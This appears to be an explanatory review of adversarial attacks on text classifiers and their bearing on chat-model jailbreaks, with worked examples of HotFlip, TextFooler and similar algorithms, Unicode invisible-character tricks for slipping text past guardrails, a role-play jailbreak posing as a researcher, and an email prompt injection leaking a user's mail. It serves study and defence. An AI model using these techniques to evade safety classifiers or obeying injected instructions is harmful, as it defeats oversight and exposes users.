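# What a Decade of Adversarial Text Attacks Teaches About Jailbreak Robustness

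## What text attacks and jailbreaks are, and how they differ

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs with slightly altered pixels. Since about 2016, researchers have also attacked text classifiers, changing letters or swapping synonyms until the model mislabels a news story or film review. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Both exploit the gap between a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs and its behaviour on the worst input an opponent can find. When jailbreaks became a research subject in 2023, researchers had already spent about seven years on text attacks and had produced many attacks and defences and a few proofs. How much of that work applies to jailbreaks depends on how similar the two problems are.

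### Fooling a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a probability for each of several fixed labels. It processes the text as a sequence of tokens, which may be characters, whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. During training, developers show it texts with the correct labels and measure its error with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which grows as that probability falls. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls when each number in the calculation changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's internal parameters, its weights, to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the input and changes the input to raise the loss, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial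 Machine Learning*.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did this to a classifier that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday in a mood of optimism, and the classifier correctly labeled it World with 57% probability. *HotFlip* changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier then labeled the item Science/Technology with 95% probability, so the loss rose from about 0.56 to at least 3.0. Text has no slopes of its own, because nothing lies halfway between a d and a P. HotFlip therefore uses the gradient only to estimate which single swap would raise the loss most, and then makes that swap.

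A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Ebrahimi and colleagues assumed white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, and a query budget may limit the number of inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box attacks as mainly a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without the weights can also build an attack on another model and try it on the target. If the attack works there too, it is said to transfer. A universal attack is one altered text, or one added string, that works on many inputs.

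The perturbation set is the collection of all versions of an input that an attacker is allowed to use. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts text attacks by whether they alter characters, words or sentences. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines this set for word substitutions. Each word in a film review has a list containing the original word and similar words that may replace it, and the set contains every text formed by taking one entry from each list. "Films" may become "movies", and "made" may become "delivered". A hundred words with one alternative each give 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, and the median review in the paper's dataset had 10³¹. A classifier is robust on a review if it labels every version correctly, but there are too many versions to test one by one.

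Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget and how success was judged. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 10% of a document's characters and counted a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label with at least a set confidence. A stricter threshold would make the same attack look weaker. Developers have tried to defend against such attacks with adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with the correct answers to the training data. Some have also built certified defences, which come with a proof that no input in a stated perturbation set changes the outcome.

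### Refusals, guardrails and prompt injection

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, each based on all the text before it. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token on very large amounts of text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) notes that the resulting model follows instructions poorly and reproduces the abuse in its training data. Developers then train it further on tasks phrased as instructions and on human ratings of its answers, which make the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. The preferred answers include refusals of harmful requests. In the resulting aligned chat model, a refusal is a likely continuation of certain requests, but rewording a request can make refusal unlikely.

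Developers may add guardrails, which are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes three kinds. One checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, another checks the answer alone, and an "exchange" classifier checks the answer together with the prompt, which helps with answers that look innocent in isolation. A guardrail also has to avoid interfering with ordinary use. The paper's system flagged one in 2,000 exchanges (0.05%) in real traffic.

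Carlini and colleagues recount an early jailbreak of ChatGPT that needed no technical skill. The user claimed to be a researcher studying the harms of language models and asked for help writing test cases of what a model should not say.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) argues in a blog post, though people often use the second term for both. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model processes for an honest user, for example in an email that makes an assistant leak the user's correspondence. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak. The official vocabulary blurs this distinction a little, because Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party kind "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" prompt injection for some attacks by the user.

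### The two problems side by side

Let f be a classifier, x a text with the true label y, and B(x) the perturbation set around x. The classifier attacker looks for

x′ in B(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y, while y remains the true label of x′.

Let M be an aligned chat model and g a harmful request that it refuses. The jailbreaker looks for

any text p such that Judge(M(p), g) = true,

where Judge is a person or program that returns "true" if the answer fulfils the request. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines success in this way. Its judge compares the answer with the original request g and ignores the rewritten prompt p, because the rewriting may have disguised the intent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lets p range over all sequences of tokens, of any length. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) replaces the judge with a set of unsafe responses and asks for a prompt whose answer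 falls inside it. None of the three keeps p close to anything.

The bound on the attacker has thus disappeared, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this to a difference in what counts as an error. Whether a classifier's label is wrong depends on the input. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so research on classifiers needs a limit that keeps the input the same in substance. A harmful answer is wrong whatever the input was, so attackers may use role-play, very long prompts or strings of gibberish. Carlini and colleagues point out that a chat service does keep one restriction, which is that users control only their own messages, while the software inserts the markers that separate turns.

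This contrast describes the research problems better than it describes actual attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out five degrees of freedom an attacker might have, from making only changes that no human can detect to submitting any input at all. It found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would be limited to undetectable changes. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch. The small bounded change was a simplification that made progress measurable. Jailbreak researchers could adopt a similar limit, such as a fixed number of added tokens, but according to Rando and colleagues they have largely avoided this and study unbounded attackers instead.

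A second consequence is that jailbreaks are harder to score than attacks on classifiers. With a classifier, the tester compares the output label with the correct one. Someone still has to check that the altered text deserves its old label, since changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer too. In jailbreak research, the tester has to judge the output instead. Carlini and colleagues searched answers for words from a list, which gave the wrong result in a few cases, such as when a model swore at the user and then took it back as a joke. Later researchers used another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues report that many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage could also count as a success, though the user learns nothing from the answer.

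*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that no standard definition of a valid jailbreak exists, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) studies how different judges interpret the same answers. Two published success rates may therefore differ only because they came from different judges. The difficulty of defining a jailbreak also weakens the argument that jailbreaks should be the easier problem because a chat model only has to avoid certain content, while a classifier must be right about everything. Rando and colleagues reply that the content can take many forms, and that a user can collect it in pieces through innocent-looking questions.

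Finally, a jailbreak doesn't have to look normal to a human reader, as an altered film review does, because only the person who typed it needs to read it. Concealment does matter when a guardrail screens the prompts. Some filters reject prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability, which catches much gibberish. A guardrail is also a text classifier, so getting a harmful request past it means changing the label while keeping the meaning. Results from the older field should therefore apply more directly to guardrails than to the chat models behind them.

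### From spam filters to chat models

The dates up to 2016 come from the histories given by Vassilev and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Most early work on text was about attacks. Of the 47 papers Wang and colleagues had collected by late 2019, one specialised in defence and three in testing and verification.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Researchers construct adversarial examples against linear spam filters |
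| 2013 | Two groups independently use gradients to build adversarial examples, one of them against neural networks that classify images |
| 2016 | The first attacks on neural networks that classify text appear |
| 2017 | Ebrahimi and colleagues use gradients to choose single-letter changes |
| 2018 | Gilmer and colleagues question whether small-change attacks match any real threat |
| 2019 | Jia and colleagues train classifiers with proofs against word substitution |
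| 2022 | Prompt injection gets its name; OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and users begin to share jailbreaks |
| 2023 | Carlini and colleagues find that existing text attacks mostly fail on an aligned chat model; weeks later another group publishes automatically found suffixes that transfer between models |
| 2025 | NIST publishes definitions that cover both classifiers and chat models |
| 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues describe a guardrail system cheap enough for everyday use |

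### Three lessons that may or may not hold

Carlini and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether what researchers had learned about attacks and defences would carry over to aligned chat models. Three of the older lessons are specific enough to test.

**Attacks transfer between models.** An attack built on one chat model should also work on others that the attacker can't access. Vassilev and colleagues report that single perturbations transferred between image classifiers of different design, which suggests that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Chat models from different companies have different refusal training and guardrails, so their boundaries may be less alike. The lesson fails if an attack succeeds on a new model only about as often as the same request without the attack, and it applies much less widely if attacks transfer only between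 closely related models.

**Defences look stronger than they are.** A test finds only the failures its attack can find, so a weak attack makes any defence look good. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be less robust than reported. This lesson would be wrong for chat models if their defences kept most of their reported strength under adaptive attack. Carlini allowed in a talk that text might be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer possible inputs, but added that nobody knew how to evaluate such a defence reliably.

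**Attackers and defenders take turns.** Cunningham and colleagues assume that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find ways around defences that used to work. Gilmer and colleagues observe that research on defences usually had the defender commit to one model and then face every possible attacker. They add that a defender who moves second can train on the attacks already seen and has a significant advantage. The operator of a chat service can move second repeatedly. New attacks might therefore keep appearing while each takes more effort than the last, which would favour the defender. A certified defence would end this cycle for the set of perturbations it covers, but that is of limited use to a developer whose users may type anything.

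## Experiments with character changes

Changing single characters is the simplest way to attack a text classifier. In most of these experiments, people could still read the altered text, so the classifier's errors came from how it processes words.

### How HotFlip chooses a letter

HotFlip attacks classifiers that take in text one character at a time. Such a classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet, where the symbol present has a 1 and all others have a 0. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss J changes with each entry, so Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the effect of the swap as

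change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a),

where x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the two letters at that position. This is a first-order estimate. It assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from one letter to the other, which is rarely exact but is often good enough to rank the options.

Take the word "mood" and an alphabet of only four symbols. The gradients below are invented.

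| Position and letter | d | m | o | P | Best swap | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: m | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | m to P | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| 2: o | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | o to P | 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4 |
| 3: o | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | o to P | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| 4: d | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | d to P | 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 |

The largest gradient, 1.3, is for a P in the second position, but the "o" already there has a gradient of 0.9, so that swap gains only 0.4. HotFlip picks the swap in the last row, which produces "mooP".

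Filling in such a table for a whole text takes only one forward pass of the classifier and one backward pass for the gradients. Trying every swap directly would take 13,800 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because it shifts every later letter in the word by one place.

One flip often isn't enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising altered texts, makes one more change to each, adds the new estimate to the running total, and again keeps the best ten. It recomputes the gradients at each step because the earlier changes shift them.

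Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on 120,000 items from AG's News, a standard collection. HotFlip could change at most 10% of the characters and could not turn a word into another word in the classifier's vocabulary, since that might have changed the meaning. It succeeded on more than 90% of items even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. When success required only 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Crowd workers sorted 600 items, half of them altered, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones.

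### Attacks without gradients

HotFlip needs the model's weights, which someone attacking a commercial service doesn't have. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, which needs only the classifier's scores. It ranks the words by importance, for example by replacing each one with an "unknown word" marker and recording how far the score for the predicted label falls. It then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one.

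With a budget of 30 edits, the best ranking method cut a word-based classifier's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets. On AG's News, one version of the attack lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%, while misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 89.3%, so the choice of words evidently matters a great deal. But 30 edits is a generous budget for that dataset, where the average item has about 41 words. That many edits could put a typo in nearly three words out of four, which any reader would notice. The spam result is stronger evidence of the attack's effectiveness, because accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8% even though those emails averaged 190 words.

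*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to commercial services. The method finds the sentences that contribute most to the label, then the most important words in them. For each word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the whole word with a related one. It keeps the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The attack fails if a separate model rates the altered text as too different in meaning from the original.

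On film reviews, TextBugger's success rate against ten sentiment services and models ranged from 65.7% to 100%, with between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words changed. The rate was 100% against both Amazon's and Microsoft's services. TextBugger succeeded 60.1% of the time against Perspective, Google's detector of abusive comments. Crowd workers gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts.

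The figures for words changed may not hold elsewhere. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which proposes a rival attack, reran TextBugger on other data and found that it changed more than 59% of the words on average. TextBugger also altered nearly 98% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages, which would break the links. *ReinforceBug* therefore calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. A tight limit on the number of edits would have made the results easier to compare.

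### Typos that nobody optimised

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks, without searching for edits that would harm the translation, and gave the transcripts to systems that translate into English. They made some errors artificially, by swapping two letters in each longer word, replacing one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, or scrambling all the letters in each word. The rest were real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and these replaced roughly 40% to 50% of the words.

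BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. One German system scored 34.79 on clean text, 14.02 with real mistakes, 9.25 with swapped letters, 6.40 with keyboard typos and 1.02 with scrambled words. The damage was much heavier than HotFlip's. Still, a native German speaker had no trouble translating a sample sentence with scrambled letters that the systems failed to translate.

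Training on damaged text helped mostly against the same kind of damage. A German system trained on keyboard typos scored 33.28 on keyboard typos, 1.16 on scrambled words and 13.88 on real mistakes. Training on a mixture of scrambling, typos and real mistakes gave scores of about 30 or above on every kind of damaged text, but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on artificial errors alone did little to help a system handle real ones, which often come from how a word sounds. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported better results with a different mixture of artificial errors. The training recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real mistakes, and scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

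### Why one letter matters

The effect of a character edit depends on how the model divides up text. A word-based classifier looks each word up in a dictionary and gives every word it can't find the same "unknown" representation. Gao and colleagues point out that there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings, while a typical dictionary holds at most 50,000 words. A misspelling therefore almost always turns a word into an unknown one, and it hardly matters which letter the attacker changes.

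Character-based models build a representation for any string, but the representation of an altered word can be far from that of the original, so these models are not necessarily safer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words with the closest representations were "moral", "coral" and variants of "moral", and "local" was not in the top five.

Models that use pieces of words have a similar problem, because a typo breaks the word into different pieces. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared the designs on short film reviews, with an attacker who tried every permitted single-character edit until one worked. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for a word-based model, from 70.3% to 32.6% for a character-based one, and from 90.3% to 45.8% for BERT, a widely used language model that works with word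 pieces. They argue that most misspellings of a word become the same input in a word-based model, while each one becomes a new input in the other two, which gives the attacker more chances.

People can work out a misspelled word from its remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. Belinkov and Bisk cite an experiment in which noisy text slowed readers by only 11%. The models had mostly been trained on clean text, where nothing required "loral" and "local" to have similar representations. Training on noisy text improved their performance, which suggests that much of the weakness came from having seen too few misspellings.

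### Text that looks unchanged

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Display software turns the sequence into shapes on a screen, but a language model processes the sequence itself. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploited the difference with four kinds of edit:

- invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen;
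- look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a";
- control characters that display text in a different order from the stored one, which exist so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear alongside English;
- control characters that delete a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

In one example, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234. The digits were stored in reverse order, so a translation system produced a French sentence with account 4321. In another example, an abuse detector's score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2% with no visible change to the text.

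Boucher and colleagues looked for effective edits with an evolutionary search that needs only the model's outputs. It starts from 32 random sets of edits, combines them and keeps the better ones, for up to ten rounds. They tested eight models from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. One of them judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five edits, the attack made this model give the target answer in up to 80.0% of cases. About a third of all cases would have succeeded without any edits, because one of the three target answers was the correct one. When the search used only the model's answer and not its probabilities, the rate was still 79.6%.

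Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, probably because the models' software discarded them or the training data contained them. The other three kinds of edit worked on every model.

The idea had precedents. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) used visually similar characters, which greatly reduced models' performance but had little or no effect on people's. *Fall of Giants* (2021) tried invisible characters on commercial services shortly before Boucher and colleagues, and reports that phishers had used them in 2018 to get links past Microsoft's filters. These edits remain practical. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent phones messages with invisible and look-alike characters, which survived delivery and looked the same on Android and iOS. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) adapted all four kinds of edit to source code given to GPT models.

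These attacks also undermine limits on the number of edits. Typos become more noticeable as they accumulate, but an attacker can add any number of invisible characters without changing how the text looks.

### Repairing the text before classifying it

Wang and colleagues name spelling correction and adversarial training as the two main defences for text. Li and colleagues tested a commercial spelling checker on the services they had attacked with TextBugger. The attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon and from 100% to 32.2% against Microsoft, but its success rate against Perspective fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. The checker undid fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements because the new words were spelled correctly. In translation, Belinkov and Bisk found that Google's spelling correction raised BLEU on French text with real mistakes from 16.7 to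 21.4, far below the 43.3 for clean text, and slightly lowered the score for Czech.

Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for this purpose. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change the representation. A neural network then uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word. If the network can't identify a word, the corrector can leave it unchanged, use a second network with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

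| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words passed on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector with second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best defence recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to one edit, but lowered accuracy on clean text by two points. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, it lowered accuracy by five points because it replaced correctly spelled names.

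The version with a second network made fewer errors when correcting words (6.9% against 10.6%) but protected BERT less well. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the corrector by varying the typo. If a corrector always makes the same mistake, the attacker has few outputs to choose from.

These results depended on a narrow threat model. The attacker could change only one or two characters per review, and only inside words of at least four letters. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one typo in every word. Under that limit, BERT with the corrector averaged 35.3% accuracy on six language tasks against a simple search for harmful typos. The drop from 75% shows how much a defence's score depends on the permitted edits, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks differ from the film reviews.

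Jones and colleagues replaced correction with grouping. Their method assigns each common word to a cluster and gives the classifier only the cluster's code. If a word and all its typos lead to the same code, the typo has no effect. The difficulty is that words share typos. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so protecting both completely means giving them the same code, after which the classifier can't tell them apart. The method measures stability as

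Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|,

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of different codes its typos can lead to. A second term, fidelity, penalises merging frequent words, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Stability alone would favour one code for the whole vocabulary, which would make the classifier useless. Fidelity alone would give each word its own code and leave typos free to switch between codes.

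With this method, BERT averaged 71.3% accuracy. The figure is exact for the permitted typos because each sentence produces few enough combinations of codes for a program to check them all. However, the method loses some distinctions between words, which mainly affects rare words. If "abet" shares a code with "at", the classifier will treat it much like "at".

Unicode normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the model processes it, can counter invisible and look-alike characters. Software can remove invisible characters, replace look-alikes with their common counterparts and put the stored text in the order shown on screen. Boucher and colleagues recommend these steps, but they tested a more drastic version that turns the text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion,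 and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered translation scores on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the recognition software made mistakes. Direct replacement avoids those mistakes but requires a list of look-alikes drawn from more than 140,000 characters. Removing invisible characters is easy, but some languages need them to control how letters join.

### When a chat model does the reading

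In the older experiments, a person could read the altered text but a classifier could not. When a small guardrail classifier screens the input to a chat model, the chat model takes the place of the human reader. Chat models are trained on text with many typos and can often work out what a damaged sentence means, but the guardrail may not. An attacker therefore looks for text that the chat model can interpret and the guardrail misclassifies.

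An attacker gains nothing from changes that make the text unreadable to both the guardrail and the chat model, because the chat model can't answer a request it can't decipher. The useful changes are those that the chat model can read through and the guardrail can't, and their range grows if a developer improves the chat model and leaves the guardrail as it was. Normalising the text once and giving both models the same cleaned version would remove differences in how they handle unusual characters. It would not help with misspellings that only the larger chat model can understand, so the guardrail would need a similar ability to read damaged text.

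## Experiments with synonym substitution

A spelling checker can undo many typos, but it has nothing to correct when an attacker replaces one correctly spelled word with another. These attacks swap words for synonyms until the classifier changes its label. Most rank the words in the text by their influence on the classifier, propose replacements for the most influential ones, filter out replacements that would damage the meaning or grammar, and search the remaining options for a combination that works. They can't try every combination, because even a short review has too many.

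### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, the best-known attack of this type. It is designed for an attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. All the scores in this example are invented.

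TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures the effect. The importance of a word w in a text X with the correct label y is

I(w) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w),

where F_y is the probability that the classifier gives to y. If the deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of the new label. It then drops stop words such as "the" and "but", because replacing them would break the grammar.

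| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00 |
| acting | 0.82 | 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| thin | 0.95 | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

The attack starts with "superb" and looks for synonyms by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. It takes the nearest words, up to 50, whose cosine similarity to "superb" is above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

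A replacement must then pass two filters. It must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered sentence must stay close to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. In this example, the similarity must exceed 0.80.

| Replacement for "superb" | Word similarity | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
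|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.86 | yes | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| magnificent | 0.82 | yes | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| wonderfully | 0.75 | no | rejected | |
| grand | 0.72 | yes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| lush | 0.71 | yes | 0.74, rejected | |

None of the three surviving words changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "grand", which lowers the probability most. It then tries replacements for "acting". Suppose "performance" lowers the probability to 0.47 with a sentence similarity of 0.90, and "theatrics" lowers it to 0.31 with a similarity of 0.84. Both change the label to "negative". When several words succeed, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, which here is "performance". The result is "The plot is thin but the performance is grand".

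The attack took 15 queries: one for the original review, nine for the deletions and five for the replacements that passed the filters. TextFooler ranks the words only once, whereas HotFlip recomputes its gradients after every change. Ranking once keeps the number of queries roughly proportional to the length of the text, but the ranking may be out of date by the time the attack reaches the later words.

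### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked versions of BERT trained for five classification tasks, using 1,000 texts from each collection.

| Collection | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
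| Yelp (customer reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

On IMDB, TextFooler changed BERT's label for 85% of the reviews that BERT had originally labeled correctly. It changed 6.1% of the words, which is about 13 words in a review of average length, compared with three or four in a short MR review, so the low percentage understates the edits to long texts. An LSTM, an older neural network that processes text one word at a time, did even worse than BERT, and its accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. In the fake-news task, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse.

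They also tested the parts of the attack separately. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the replacements got worse. In a review that called some animated faces "expressive", the attack changed the word to "affective" with the filter and "diction" without it. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random instead of ranking them, accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG's News.

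*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris et al., 2020) found a much smaller benefit from ranking. In one test on MR, an attack on BERT succeeded 54.0% of the time when it ranked words by deletion and 53.4% when it took them in random order. The results probably differ because this random attack could continue until it had tried every word, while the one in the TextFooler experiment was limited to a fixed number of changes. If so, ranking matters most when an attacker can change only a few words.

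### Other attacks on the same plan

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues published an attack with a more elaborate search a year before TextFooler. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 60 altered versions of the text and improves them for up to 20 generations. To alter a version, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds up to eight of its neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, then keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

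The attack also combines two versions, the parents, into a new one, the child. It is more likely to pick parents that are closer to fooling the classifier, and it takes each word of the child at random from one parent or the other. If one parent has "horrific" instead of "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" instead of "kids", the child may inherit both changes. This lets the search combine edits it found separately, whereas TextFooler edits a single version and never reverses a substitution.

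Alzantot and colleagues cut the IMDB reviews to 100 words and allowed changes to at most 20% of them. Their genetic attack fooled an LSTM on 97% of the reviews, compared with 52% for a baseline that picked words at random and greedily replaced them one at a time. Because the baseline picked words at random, the comparison doesn't show that a genetic search beats a greedy search that ranks well which words to change.

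Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, changed the ranking instead. Their attack, PWWS, starts from the observation that an influential word is useless to the attacker if no synonym does any damage. It therefore finds the best replacement for every word before deciding on the order, and scores each word as

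H(w) = φ(S(w)) · ΔP(w).

The saliency S(w) is the fall in the correct label's probability when an "unknown word" marker replaces w. The softmax function φ turns the saliencies of all the words into weights that add up to 1. ΔP(w) is the fall in probability caused by the best replacement for w. In a hypothetical example, a word with a weight of 0.5 whose best synonym lowers the probability by 0.02 scores 0.01. A word with a weight of 0.2 whose best synonym lowers it by 0.30 scores 0.06, so it is replaced first.

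PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words. It also replaces names with others of the same type that are common in texts with other labels. Against a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, it reduced accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Replacing words in reading order reduced accuracy to 10.00% but required changing 15.06% of the words, so PWWS's ordering mainly reduced the number of replacements. The difference was much smaller against an LSTM, where PWWS replaced 3.38% of the words and reading order replaced 4.34%. PWWS was much weaker on AG's News, where the convolutional network was still 56.72% accurate.

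A thesaurus or a table of word vectors offers the same synonyms for a word wherever it appears, so some don't fit the sentence. TextFooler, for example, changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". Two attacks from 2020 avoided fixed lists by having BERT propose the replacements. The original BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can suggest words that fit a particular sentence.

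*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) ranks words by hiding each one from the target classifier. It then gives the original version of BERT the complete text and collects the most probable words for every position in one pass. It leaves the original word visible because a hidden "cat" in "I like the cat" could just as well be "dog". For sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove opposites from the candidates. The table compares three attacks on the same BERT classifier for IMDB, which was 90.9% accurate before the attacks.

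| Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582.0 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42.4 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16.0 |

The genetic attack's accuracy figure comes from only 50 reviews. The speedup over TextFooler came partly from making fewer queries and partly from not running a sentence encoder during the search.

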